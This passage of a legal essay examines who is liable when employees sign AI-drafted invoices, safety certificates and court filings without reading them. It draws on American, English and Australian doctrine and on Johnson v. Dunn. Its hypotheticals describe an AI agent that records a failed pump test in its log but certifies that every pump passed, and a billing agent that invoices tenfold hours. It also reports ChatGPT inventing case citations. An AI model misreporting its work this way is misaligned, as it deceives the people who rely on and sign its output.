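Legislatures can avoid much of this difficulty by making recklessness enough for liability. The American False Claims Act does this for false claims for government money. It defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of whether the information is true, and it requires no specific intent to defraud. A violator can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The billing manager's invoice therefore falls under a much stricter law than the supplier contracts did.

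In *SuperValu*, whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging public health programmes, which often capped payment at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Safeway had charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, but apparently reported prices of up to $108. The lower court excused the companies because a reasonable person *could* have read "usual and customary" to mean the higher price. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning and looked instead to what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims. Executives' emails about a "stealthy approach" suggested that the companies might have known the prices they reported were wrong. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the companies were liable.

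The Court also explained the statute's three mental states. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a *substantial risk* that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm it. This is easier to prove than the *Global-Tech* standard, which required a high probability and deliberate actions. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitting the claim anyway. The billing manager can be reckless without deliberately avoiding any information.

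Some areas of civil law also call a person reckless if she was unaware of a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it. The Court left open whether the False Claims Act covers such a person. Gillespie (2025), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, argues that it should, partly because health-care providers are responsible for their own billing and partly because recklessness would otherwise be hard to tell apart from deliberate ignorance. The second argument is persuasive because, on the Court's definitions, almost anyone who is deliberately ignorant is also reckless, so deliberate ignorance adds little as a separate category.

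In *United States v. Krizek* (1997), the D.C. Circuit had used similar reasoning to hold a psychiatrist liable for bills he never looked at. George Krizek's wife prepared them with little or no factual basis, usually using the billing code for a 45-to-50-minute session. For one day in August 1985, she billed thirty of those sessions and one shorter one, a total of more than 22 hours of treatment. The court treated reckless disregard as an extreme form of gross negligence and held that Krizek, who had "failed utterly" to review the claims, was no less liable than his wife. It relied in part on a sponsor of the 1986 amendments, who had wanted them to cover contractors who avoided finding out whether their claims were false.

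The billing manager's case is very nearly the same, with an AI agent in place of Mrs Krizek. *SuperValu* neither confirmed nor ruled out liability of the kind imposed in *Krizek*. A court could follow *Krizek* and hold the manager liable because one glance would have revealed an impossible number of hours, or it could require proof that she was conscious of the risk.

### Tax returns signed unread

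American tax cases go further and infer what the taxpayer knew from the signature itself. Taxpayers must report their foreign bank accounts to the Treasury every year. The penalty for a non-wilful failure is at most $10,000, as the trial court explained in *United States v. Horowitz* (2019), while the penalty for a wilful failure can be half the account's balance. The ordinary tax return includes a question about foreign accounts and directs the taxpayer to the reporting rules. Many people sign returns that an accountant prepared and later say they never noticed the question.

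J. Bryan Williams failed to report two foreign accounts for the year 2000. The trial court found that his failure was not wilful, but the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *United States v. J. Williams* (2012), an opinion that doesn't bind later courts. According to The Tax Adviser (2012), the court took Williams's signature as initial evidence that he knew what the return contained, and found that its question about foreign accounts put him on notice to inquire further. Williams testified that he had paid no attention to the words on the form, which the court treated as a conscious effort to avoid learning about the reporting rule. The court concluded that this effort, together with false answers that tended to conceal the accounts, amounted to wilful blindness.

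This is hard to square with *Global-Tech*. Not reading a form shows neither that a person thinks it highly probable that he is breaking a rule nor that he is trying to avoid finding out. The false answers are better evidence, and they probably matter most. If signing were enough, a taxpayer could hardly win, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka explains. Someone who ticks "no" has filed a false return and was aware of the duty, while someone who leaves the box blank and claims not to have reviewed the return had constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that the law assigns to her because she ought to have found out. Either way, the violation is wilful. If every signature had this effect, few non-wilful violations would be left for the $10,000 limit to cover.

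Later courts have often reached the same result by finding recklessness, which is more convincing reasoning. In Mindy Norman's case, the court held that "simply not reading the return" did not protect her from what it contained. But it also relied on her repeatedly signing documents without review and on false statements she made afterwards, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In *Horowitz* (2020), the Fourth Circuit applied an objective standard, which covers risks "so obvious" that the taxpayers should have known of them. The couple had discussed with friends whether their Swiss account was taxable but never mentioned it to their accountant, the Journal of Accountancy reports, and they had their mail held in Switzerland. But in *United States v. Timberly E. Hughes* (2021), which also involved unreported accounts, the Northern District of California found wilful violations in only two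 of the four years in dispute.

These cases apply only imperfectly to AI drafts. Someone who signs an American tax return certifies that they have examined it, which someone who clicks "Approve" usually does not. The taxpayer must also answer a specific question about a specific fact, whereas the billing manager can approve the Navy invoice without stating whether one technician really worked 400 hours. If the company's software made her tick "I have checked the hours against the logs", her position would be much closer to Williams's.

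### Four people approve the same invoice

Suppose the approver trusts the billing agent because it has drafted 2,000 invoices without a complaint. She believes this one is correct, so she isn't wilfully blind in the United States and has no blind-eye knowledge in England. Under the False Claims Act, she wins if recklessness requires awareness of the risk. If *Krizek* still holds, she might lose, because the 400 hours were obviously impossible. The agent's good record would help her even then, since the Krizeks had no reliable system.

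Suppose the approver knows from an audit that 5% of the agent's drafts contain an error. She still thinks this invoice is 95% likely to be right, and some of the errors may have been wrong addresses rather than wrong hours, so she is far from believing it highly probable that the hours are false. She could be reckless, however. If most of the errors overcharge the Navy and comparing an invoice with the log takes two minutes, a 5% risk could well be substantial and is hard to justify.

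Her position gets worse if she approves in batches. If each of forty invoices has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. She still has no reason to suspect any particular invoice, so she lacks a suspicion "targeted on specific facts". But if she signs one statement that all forty are accurate, she should expect *that statement* to be false. If she has done this arithmetic and signs anyway, she doesn't believe what she is saying, so the doctrine of wilful blindness is hardly needed.

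An approver who received a warning about this draft faces more legal risk, but how much more depends on the warning. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are incorrect, and the checking software flags 90% of the incorrect ones and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 45 incorrect invoices and about 48 correct ones, so a flag with no explanation means roughly even odds of an error, which may or may not count as a high probability. A message that the invoice exceeds the time log by 360 hours is much stronger evidence. If the approver reads that message, believes it and approves the invoice without opening the log, an English court could find blind-eye knowledge. An American court applying *Global-Tech* might ask what deliberate action he took to avoid learning the truth, but under the False Claims Act the government could simply argue that he was reckless.

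The approver who switched off the error report acted deliberately, but that satisfies only half of the test. If the report had produced two hundred false alarms a day, she may have switched it off to get some work done. She would then be like Kennedy's child with the package, determined not to look but without any belief that there was something to find. If she switched it off after three reports of inflated hours on the Navy account, a jury could easily infer that she expected a fourth. A message asking the software team to stop these warnings because "we don't want them on file" would make her case much like Pentalpha's.

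### What turns a general doubt into knowledge

Everyone who uses AI agents knows that they make mistakes. This general awareness usually falls short of wilful blindness because the legal test concerns a particular falsehood. A driver knows that cars sometimes have defective brakes without believing that her own are defective. To show more than general awareness, a prosecutor or the other party needs evidence that made this draft, or this kind of statement, much more suspect than the rest.

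Repetition can give someone good reason to suspect a specific fact. In *Bank of India v Morris*, BCCI, a bank that later failed, had placed large deposits with the Bank of India, mostly on condition that it lend the money to a borrower BCCI named, in return for a margin of 0.125%. BCCI used the arrangement to disguise bad debts. The trial judge found that the Bank of India's manager, Mr Samant, didn't know of the fraud at the first transaction but did from the second onwards. An approver's knowledge could develop in the same way. One impossible invoice looks like an accident, but if the Navy sends it back and the next one charges for 380 hours by the same technician, the approver has good reason to suspect a specific fact.

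A reliable warning about the draft has the same effect, as does an audit that finds one type of error in most documents of a certain kind. If the agent gets the hours wrong in 70% of invoices for jobs that span two months, someone who approves such an invoice unread can no longer say that she expected it to be right. Statistical evidence is enough, at least under the American test, which depends on how probable she thought the fact was and not on how she came to think so. English judges may want evidence about the individual invoice.

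The law therefore gives companies a reason not to audit. If an audit reveals a 70% error rate, the company now believes that many of its invoices are wrong, which makes approving later ones legally risky. A company that never audits can say that it had no idea. The False Claims Act weakens this incentive, because refusing to audit despite a known substantial risk may itself be deliberate ignorance, but a company that has never had a complaint may not know of any such risk. The person who reads the audit is also often not the person who approves the invoices, in which case the result depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

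## What does a company know when an AI drafted and an employee signed?

The machinery company has to certify to the Navy that every pump it repairs has passed a pressure test. A test rig stores the results in a database, and an AI agent reads them and drafts the certificate. One month, one pump out of sixty fails. The agent notes the failure in its working log but drafts a certificate that all sixty passed, and a quality manager signs it without opening the results. No human has seen the failed test, although anyone at the company could have found it in two minutes.

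The Navy invoice for 400 hours raises a slightly different problem. The technician knows that he worked 40 hours, but he never sees invoices. Suppose an accounts clerk sees the figure of 400 when she enters the invoice in the ledger, but doesn't know how long the job took. The billing manager approves the invoice without reading it. Together, the employees know enough to tell that the invoice is false, but none of them does alone.

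A company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. The Navy can recover an overpayment no matter what anyone knew. But triple damages under the False Claims Act require that the company was at least reckless, and a criminal conviction for making a false claim requires knowledge.

### One employee who knew everything

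Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), American federal courts hold a company liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit, and they treat her knowledge as the company's. Diamantis (2019) explains in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the employee can be the most junior person in the most distant office, and that courts have held companies liable even for employees who disobeyed explicit instructions. But prosecutors must find one employee who had all the knowledge the crime requires.

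The company is not guilty over the invoice, because neither the billing manager nor anyone else put the facts together. If she had noticed the 400 hours, known they were wrong and sent the invoice anyway, the company would be guilty along with her. The certificate is an even clearer case, because the AI agent is not an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a companion to the contracts Restatement, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the agent has no knowledge to pass on to the company. If a clerk had read the results and typed the certificate, the company would have known about the failed pump, so giving that job to software has left the company knowing less about its own work.

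Recklessness is easier to attribute, since one person can be reckless without knowing the facts. If the quality manager knew that the agent sometimes misreported test results and signed anyway, the government could rely on her recklessness under the False Claims Act. On securities fraud, *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on a California corporate law blog, suggests that when a company uses AI to draft a misleading disclosure to investors, the question may be whether using AI for this was itself reckless. In securities fraud cases, many American courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care. By late 2026, having an AI draft a disclosure can hardly be that extreme, but publishing its figures without checking them at all might be.

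Diamantis's main objection to respondeat superior is that it rewards companies for spreading information thinly among employees. He gives an example based on the prosecution of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric after a pipeline explosion. The office staff know the safety standards and the field staff know how the company runs the pipeline, but nobody knows that the company is breaking the standards. Under respondeat superior, it makes no difference whether the two groups never talked because of a technical fault, to save money, or because an executive had cut the connection to protect the company. Even the doctrine of wilful blindness might not apply to that executive, since she kept other people ignorant, not herself. With AI agents, she would only need to change a setting so that approvers no longer see the agent's warnings.

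### The directing mind in England

English criminal law traditionally attributes far less to a company. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords held that the manager, who ran one of Tesco's hundreds of shops, was another person. Only those who represented Tesco's "directing mind and will", essentially the board and anyone to whom it had delegated its powers, counted as Tesco itself.

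Suppose the customer for the pumps is the Royal Navy. Under the *Tesco* approach, the company might not know about the failed pump even if the quality manager had read the result and signed anyway. The rule favours large companies because their directors are rarely involved in testing, whereas the owner of a workshop with five employees probably signs the certificates himself.

The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, relaxed this approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used funds under their company's control to buy a large stake in a listed company without making the disclosure required by law. Their board knew nothing about it. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should choose the person whose knowledge counts by looking at the purpose of the rule. A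 duty to disclose share purchases promptly would achieve little if a company knew only what its board knew, so the knowledge of the manager who made the purchase was enough. A court could use the same reasoning to choose the quality manager for a rule about test certificates, but that would not help the Royal Navy, because she didn't know about the failed pump either.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made it easier to convict large companies in the United Kingdom. If a senior manager commits a listed economic crime, such as fraud or false accounting, while acting within her actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending this rule to all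 crimes, which may now be in force. Under either version, the senior manager must commit the crime herself, including its mental element, so this rule does not make the company guilty if she signed an AI draft in good faith.

Cheong concludes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English company law has no stable framework for fault spread across an organisation. Several Australian statutes go further than *Tesco* and attribute the state of mind of any officer, employee or agent to the company. But Bant (2025) notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that these statutes still require one individual who had the whole state of mind.

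### Adding up what employees know

The best-known attempt to do without such a person is the First Circuit's decision in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of them until a grand jury subpoenaed it.

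The trial judge applied the doctrine of collective knowledge, telling the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their employees and would otherwise benefit from doing so.

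The court may not have needed to rely on collective knowledge. A witness testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". Her knowledge and intent could have supported the bank's conviction under ordinary respondeat superior. But the jury acquitted her, the other head teller and McDonough, and convicted only the bank.

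The jury may have used another route the judge had offered. Jurors could find that the bank acted wilfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference", and she told them to consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. A prosecutor could find plenty to argue on those points against a company that lets an AI agent write safety certificates and gives the signer no time to read them. But this route depends on a statute in which "wilfully" includes indifference to a legal duty, and most fraud offences require more.

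Diamantis finds a gap in the logic of collective knowledge. Suppose two tellers at different branches each pay $5,500 to the same customer on the same day, and a third employee knows the $10,000 rule. Pooling what they know gives the bank only three separate facts. Somebody still has to recognise that it is the same customer, add the two amounts and compare the total with $10,000. Courts that treat the bank as knowing the answer have also attributed that inference to it. Without some limit on this, a company would know everything that follows from what its employees know.

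Later courts have been wary of collective knowledge. By 2019, according to Diamantis, only one court had unambiguously endorsed the doctrine since its introduction into corporate criminal law. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes how courts have pulled back from it. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act because it would impose triple damages for "a type of loose constructive knowledge". In the Pacific Gas and Electric case, the trial judge let the indictment stand although prosecutors had told the grand jury it could consider all the employees' actions together. But his final instructions allowed the trial jury to find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

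The D.C. Circuit's ruling largely settles the question of the invoice. The government has to show that someone, most likely the billing manager, was reckless, or that the company deliberately kept its employees apart. It cannot simply combine the technician's 40 hours with the clerk's 400. Nyquist and her colleagues report that courts have left room for the argument that a company deliberately kept its employees apart.

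Even the broadest version of the collective knowledge doctrine doesn't cover the certificate, because it adds up what *employees* know, and no employee knew about the failed test. The result would change if an engineer had seen and understood the log entry while debugging the agent. A company whose engineers read its logs may therefore know more than one that never checks them.

### The Justice Department and "collective intent"

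Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct the law attributes to it. Galeotti allowed for exceptions but said the department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered through an organisation.

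The debate that followed depends on the difference between collective knowledge and collective intent. Suppose that one employee certifies to the government that her company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, while a colleague who doesn't know about the certificate knows of a conflict. Collective knowledge would mean that the company knew both facts, and collective intent would mean that it also lied, although neither employee did. Courts have generally rejected collective intent, and Nyquist and her colleagues think that the department is stepping back mainly from that idea. They are defence lawyers and welcome the change, but they expect it to have a limited effect because the law was already narrow. They also warn companies not to relax, since policies change and prosecutors may treat internal barriers to information as deliberate.

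For AI drafts, the policy could matter more than they suggest. If an agent writes false certificates and employees sign them without reading them, there may be nobody to charge, and under this policy the company would normally escape prosecution too. When people write the certificates, investigators can usually find somebody who knew they were false, and the company's liability follows from that person's. The policy covers only criminal cases, so a whistleblower can still sue under the False Claims Act.

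### Knowledge as what would be easy to work out

Diamantis's own proposal for American law starts from the difference between having information and knowing what it adds up to. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information she needs to say whether she has five dollars, but she doesn't know until she adds the amounts and gets $4.94. He thinks respondeat superior treats too much of what a company holds as mere information, while the collective knowledge doctrine treats too much of it as knowledge.

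He proposes treating a company as knowing whatever any employee knows through her job, plus any inference from the employees' knowledge that is not too distant. The distance depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take for this particular company to set up and run a system that collects the facts and puts an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the share of similar companies that already have such a system. A court should find knowledge more readily when the inference takes less effort and is more obvious. To keep the test stricter than one of reasonableness, he requires that the inference be relatively effortless and that a large majority of comparable companies be able to make it.

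The invoice would probably meet this test. The technician knows one number, the clerk has seen the other, and software can compare them for a fraction of a cent. If most Navy contractors run such a check, then under this test the machinery company knew that its invoice was false. Every company will know more in this sense as AI makes checks cheaper. Diamantis intends this, because he wants companies to invest more in compliance when it costs less.

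The proposal would make trials more expensive, because experts would have to testify about costs and industry practice. It would also make a company's knowledge depend on its competitors. If no contractor checks its invoices, the falsehood isn't obvious for any of them. Diamantis answers that regulators can raise an industry's standard, but a company that overcharges the Navy in the meantime benefits from everyone else's carelessness. The certificate is harder still, because his test starts from what employees know. A court would have to extend the test considerably to start from what the agent recorded.

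### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends and knows, a theory called systems intentionality. On this theory, a company that repeatedly runs a process must know the main features that make it work, since otherwise the process would succeed only by coincidence. She treats automated tools as part of the system, so it makes little sense to look for a human whose thoughts they carry out.

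Bant gives the example of a cook who says she is following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. An observer can conclude that she meant to make pancakes without reading her mind, especially if she makes them every week. If she says it was a mistake, Bant would require her to prove it, for example by showing that the food processor broke down.

The theory has some support from the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses funded by government student loans. It removed enrolment safeguards that had reduced a known risk of enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they were signing up. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that all the judges found this unconscionable under the Australian Consumer Law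 and held an executive liable as an accessory. *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, by the law firm Ashurst, adds that the college's conduct was unconscionable even though there was no evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

Justice Gordon relied on Bant's work and wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman used similar reasoning but limited it to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant considers this too narrow because bad practices often develop without anyone approving them. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, calls the decision "a portal to a brand-new world" and predicts that it will cover wrongdoing through AI. Bant is more cautious and describes the court's endorsement as partial. The case concerned one civil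 statute, and later decisions will have to establish how far the reasoning extends.

Systems intentionality suits AI agents well when an error is part of a pattern. If the machinery company's agent recorded failed tests as passes month after month and the company kept using it, an Australian court could conclude that the company knew how its certificates were produced. The case would be stronger, and close to *Productivity Partners*, if the software had once blocked certificates after failed tests and the company had removed that check to save time. A single wrong certificate looks much more like the broken food processor. The theory can show that a company knew how its process worked, but not necessarily that it knew one particular pump had failed in March. Bant's burden of proof would also be difficult to use in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's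 state of mind.

### A formula for corporate knowledge

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a way to measure corporate knowledge directly. It builds on the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind if the person uses it in the right way. Perrier applies this argument to a company's databases, search tools and language models. How well a company knows a fact then depends on how quickly and reliably it can establish that fact.

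For each method of establishing a fact, let T be the expected time it takes, τ a reference time that suits the context, and ε the total error rate. The score is

S = (1 + T/τ)⁻¹ × (1 − ε).

The first factor falls from 1 towards 0 as the search gets slower. The total error combines the chance that the search misses the right record (r), the chance that the language model misstates it (g) and the chance that the final check goes wrong (v). If these errors are independent,

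ε = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v).

A company's score is the score of its best available method. The company knows the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which would be higher when more is at stake.

Suppose an AI search of the test database takes 2 minutes, and a court considers 10 minutes a suitable reference time for a safety certificate. The time factor is 1/(1 + 2/10), or about 0.83. If the three error rates are 4%, 3% and 2%, the probability that the search is right is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.91. The score is 0.83 × 0.91, or about 0.76. The company passes because its score is above 0.7, the threshold Perrier uses in his simulations.

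If the company ran the search and got the answer, Perrier would find actual knowledge, provided the score still passed after allowing for uncertainty about the error rates. If the company could have run the search but didn't, he would find constructive knowledge. An order not to run such a cheap and reliable search would be evidence of wilful blindness.

The result depends heavily on the reference time. If the court chose 5 minutes instead of 10, the score would drop to 0.65 and the company would not count as knowing about the pump, even with the same facts. Perrier suggests that researchers could derive thresholds from regulators' guidance and enforcement practice, but he gives no method for choosing τ.

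In his own simulation, he created 62 documents for two imaginary companies, one with a slow keyword search and the other with an AI search. In the task meant to illustrate actual knowledge, the keyword search found every relevant document without error in 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, below the threshold. The AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. By this measure, the first company didn't know what it had just correctly looked up. Speed is relevant to what a company should have found out, but it shouldn't affect whether the company knows something once somebody has the answer.

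### Is a searchable record knowledge?

The more basic objection to Perrier's metric is that information does not become knowledge just because someone could retrieve it. A person with a good encyclopedia doesn't know the population of every town in it. Before anyone can search for a failed test, they have to think to ask whether a test failed, and the formula has no term for that. Under the metric, a company with good search software would know millions of facts that nobody had any reason to look up. It could also reduce its knowledge by deleting its logs or buying worse software, which is the opposite of what Perrier wants.

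This objection is strong against using the metric for fraud, which depends on what somebody believed. It is much weaker for constructive knowledge, because what a company ought to have found out already depends on what information was within its reach. Courts can usefully organise that evidence with the metric, even if its values are imprecise. For example, it is hard to excuse signing a safety certificate without first doing a two-minute search.

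An agent's log is also more than a record that someone could have searched. The agent that drafted the certificate had already retrieved the failed test and written it down as part of its task, without anyone having to think to look for it. If the clerk's knowledge would have counted as the company's, there is a good argument for treating the log entry the same way, at least in civil cases. Otherwise a company could avoid being held to know something by automating the work of the people who used to know it.

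The argument has limits. Perrier points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. A line about a failed test may therefore be a misreading or a passing guess, and an agent can write thousands of lines a day. A court should be more willing to rely on a line if the agent was doing a job the company had assigned to it, the line was clear and correct, and the system could easily have shown it to the signer. Even then, convicting a company of fraud because of a line no human had read would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word.

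The same reasoning applies to the supplier whose review software flagged the reversed liability cap in a report that nobody opened. Under the traditional rules in England, Australia and the United States, the supplier probably did not know of the mistake, because none of its people did. The machinery company would have to argue that the supplier had used the software to do a lawyer's job and should therefore be treated as knowing what it found. That argument is reasonable but largely untested.

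### Liability that needs no knowledge

Legislatures and courts can also avoid the problem by making people responsible for how a company finds things out. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, places this duty on directors. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) arose after employees of a health-care company had made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they set up no reporting system at all, or consciously fail to monitor the one they have.

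Shareholders therefore don't have to prove that the directors knew about a particular falsehood, but they must prove bad faith, which is difficult. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, survived an early challenge. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A board that lets AI agents certify pumps for warships and never asks whether anyone checks the certificates would be in a similar position. Perrier argues that directors have a weaker excuse for ignorance when a search takes milliseconds. But directors who receive a quarterly report on the agent's errors and respond badly to it are usually safe from such claims, since incompetence is not bad faith. Any damages also go to the company rather than the Navy.

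The United Kingdom's Parliament created a failure-to-prevent offence for bribery in 2010, then added others in 2017 for helping people evade tax and in 2023 for fraud. Under the fraud offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The organisation can be guilty even if its directors knew nothing about the fraud. Australia has had a similar offence for the bribery of foreign officials since 2024.

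These offences don't require proof that a directing mind was at fault, but they still require a human wrongdoer. A person can commit fraud in England by making a statement that she knows *might* be untrue, if she is dishonest and means to gain by it or cause a loss. A quality manager who has worked out that the agent hides failed tests, and who signs to meet her targets, could well meet that definition. The company would then need to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. If she simply trusted the agent, there was no fraud for the company to prevent. The agent cannot commit fraud itself, because it is not a legal person.

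A legislature could close this gap by making a company liable for any false safety certificate it issues, whoever or whatever drafted it, unless the company had taken reasonable care to catch the error. The law in *Tesco* worked similarly. Tesco escaped liability because it persuaded the courts that it had a good system for checking its shops, not because nobody senior knew about the washing powder.

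## What must lawyers, directors and other professionals check before they sign?

A good checking system was enough for Tesco, but some professionals have a duty to check in person, and by signing they certify that they have done so. The legal questions are how much they must check and whose work they may rely on.

### Reasonable inquiry under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in American federal civil cases. Under the rule's text, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a lawyer who presents a paper certifies, among other things, that existing law supports her arguments or that she has a serious case for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The official notes on the 1993 revision, as quoted in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, treat it as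 obvious that someone must read a paper before filing it.

Before 1983, people who signed court papers needed only an honest belief in what they were signing. The rulemakers concluded that this standard wasn't working and replaced it with an objective one, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them to catch copiers. It accused a competitor, Chromatic, of copying ten of these errors, and Business Guides' president signed the request for an emergency court order. The judge's law clerk then spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error.

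An employee had compiled the list of planted errors by comparing the directory with questionnaires filled in by the businesses, and had mistakenly assumed that the questionnaires were right wherever the two differed. Often the directory was right, because a proofreader had corrected it. The Court held that good faith did not excuse a signer who had not made a reasonable inquiry. Business Guides lost its lawsuit and had to pay $13,865.66.

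The magistrate who investigated did not recommend sanctioning the client's law firm for the first filing, because the firm had relied on a sophisticated client that led it to believe the matter was urgent. But a few minutes' work then showed that three of the ten accusations were wrong, and he did recommend a sanction for the firm's failure to investigate the other seven. The same reasoning should apply to a lawyer who finds one invented case in an AI draft, corrects it and files the rest unchecked.

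The duty is also personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed sanctions only against the lawyer who had signed, not against his firm, even if he signed on the firm's behalf. Since the 1993 revision, a firm is normally liable together with its lawyer, but the signer's own responsibility remains "nondelegable". The signer can ask an assistant to do the checking, but is responsible if the assistant doesn't do it. The 1983 notes soften this a little by listing reliance on another lawyer as a factor in whether an inquiry was reasonable.

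### Five false citations in Alabama

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama applied these ideas to a group of lawyers, only one of whom knew that AI was involved. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, filed two routine motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him produce documents and answer written questions. The motions contained five false citations. One was to a supposed 2021 federal court ruling on the timing of depositions, but the only case anyone could find by that name was a 1939 appeal over a traffic offence. Johnson's lawyers noticed, and Dunn's lawyers admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT.

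William Cranford had drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, the partners Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added the results without looking any up. Cranford checked the additions for typos and grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He didn't usually check citations that came from a partner. Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion. He skimmed the facts and headings of the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes, since Reeves had already reviewed it.

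Lunsford's name was in the signature block of both motions. The first also listed Daniel Chism, an associate who had received copies of the emails, and the second listed Lynette Potter, whom Cranford had included by mistake. Reeves relied on ChatGPT, Cranford relied on Reeves, and Lunsford relied on both of them. The purchasing manager and her legal department had the same misunderstanding, since each thought the other had checked the contracts.

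Judge Anna Manasco found that the obvious rules did not cover what the lawyers had done. Rule 11 exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, because its drafters expected other rules to deal with them, but those rules do not cover false statements of law. Alabama's ethics rules forbid a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court, but these statements were false because nobody had checked them, and the judge would not extend the rule beyond its wording. She was left with the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which federal judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia can use only against bad faith or its equivalent, a standard that ordinary recklessness does not meet.

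She easily found Reeves at fault, because he had ignored repeated warnings and broken his firm's policy, which required written permission and full checks. Cranford didn't know about the AI, but he had made no effort to verify the citations, and even a spot check would have exposed them. Lunsford had let Cranford use his name and was the lawyer chiefly responsible for the client's cases. He had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to, and he said this was how his team normally worked. He also asked to be excused from the hearing, hours after she demanded an explanation. She found the conduct of all three "tantamount to bad faith".

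She released Chism and Potter because they had not worked on the motions or supervised anyone who did, and nothing suggested that Chism had let anyone sign for him. She released the firm because it had warned its lawyers about invented citations since June 2023 and had investigated thoroughly. It had hired another firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

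The finding against Cranford and Lunsford stretches the idea of bad faith, since neither suspected anything. Under the English blind-eye test, they would have been merely careless. The decision makes more sense if a signature is a statement about checking. Cranford didn't know the citations were false, but he knew he hadn't looked at them, and he told the court he understood his signature to mean that he was verifying the contents.

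The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. They also had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. She chose these measures over a fine because she thought fines had failed to deter other lawyers. Butler Snow had pointed out that real cases supported the same points of law, but she called that "pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it.

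### The duty in England and the rulings of 2026

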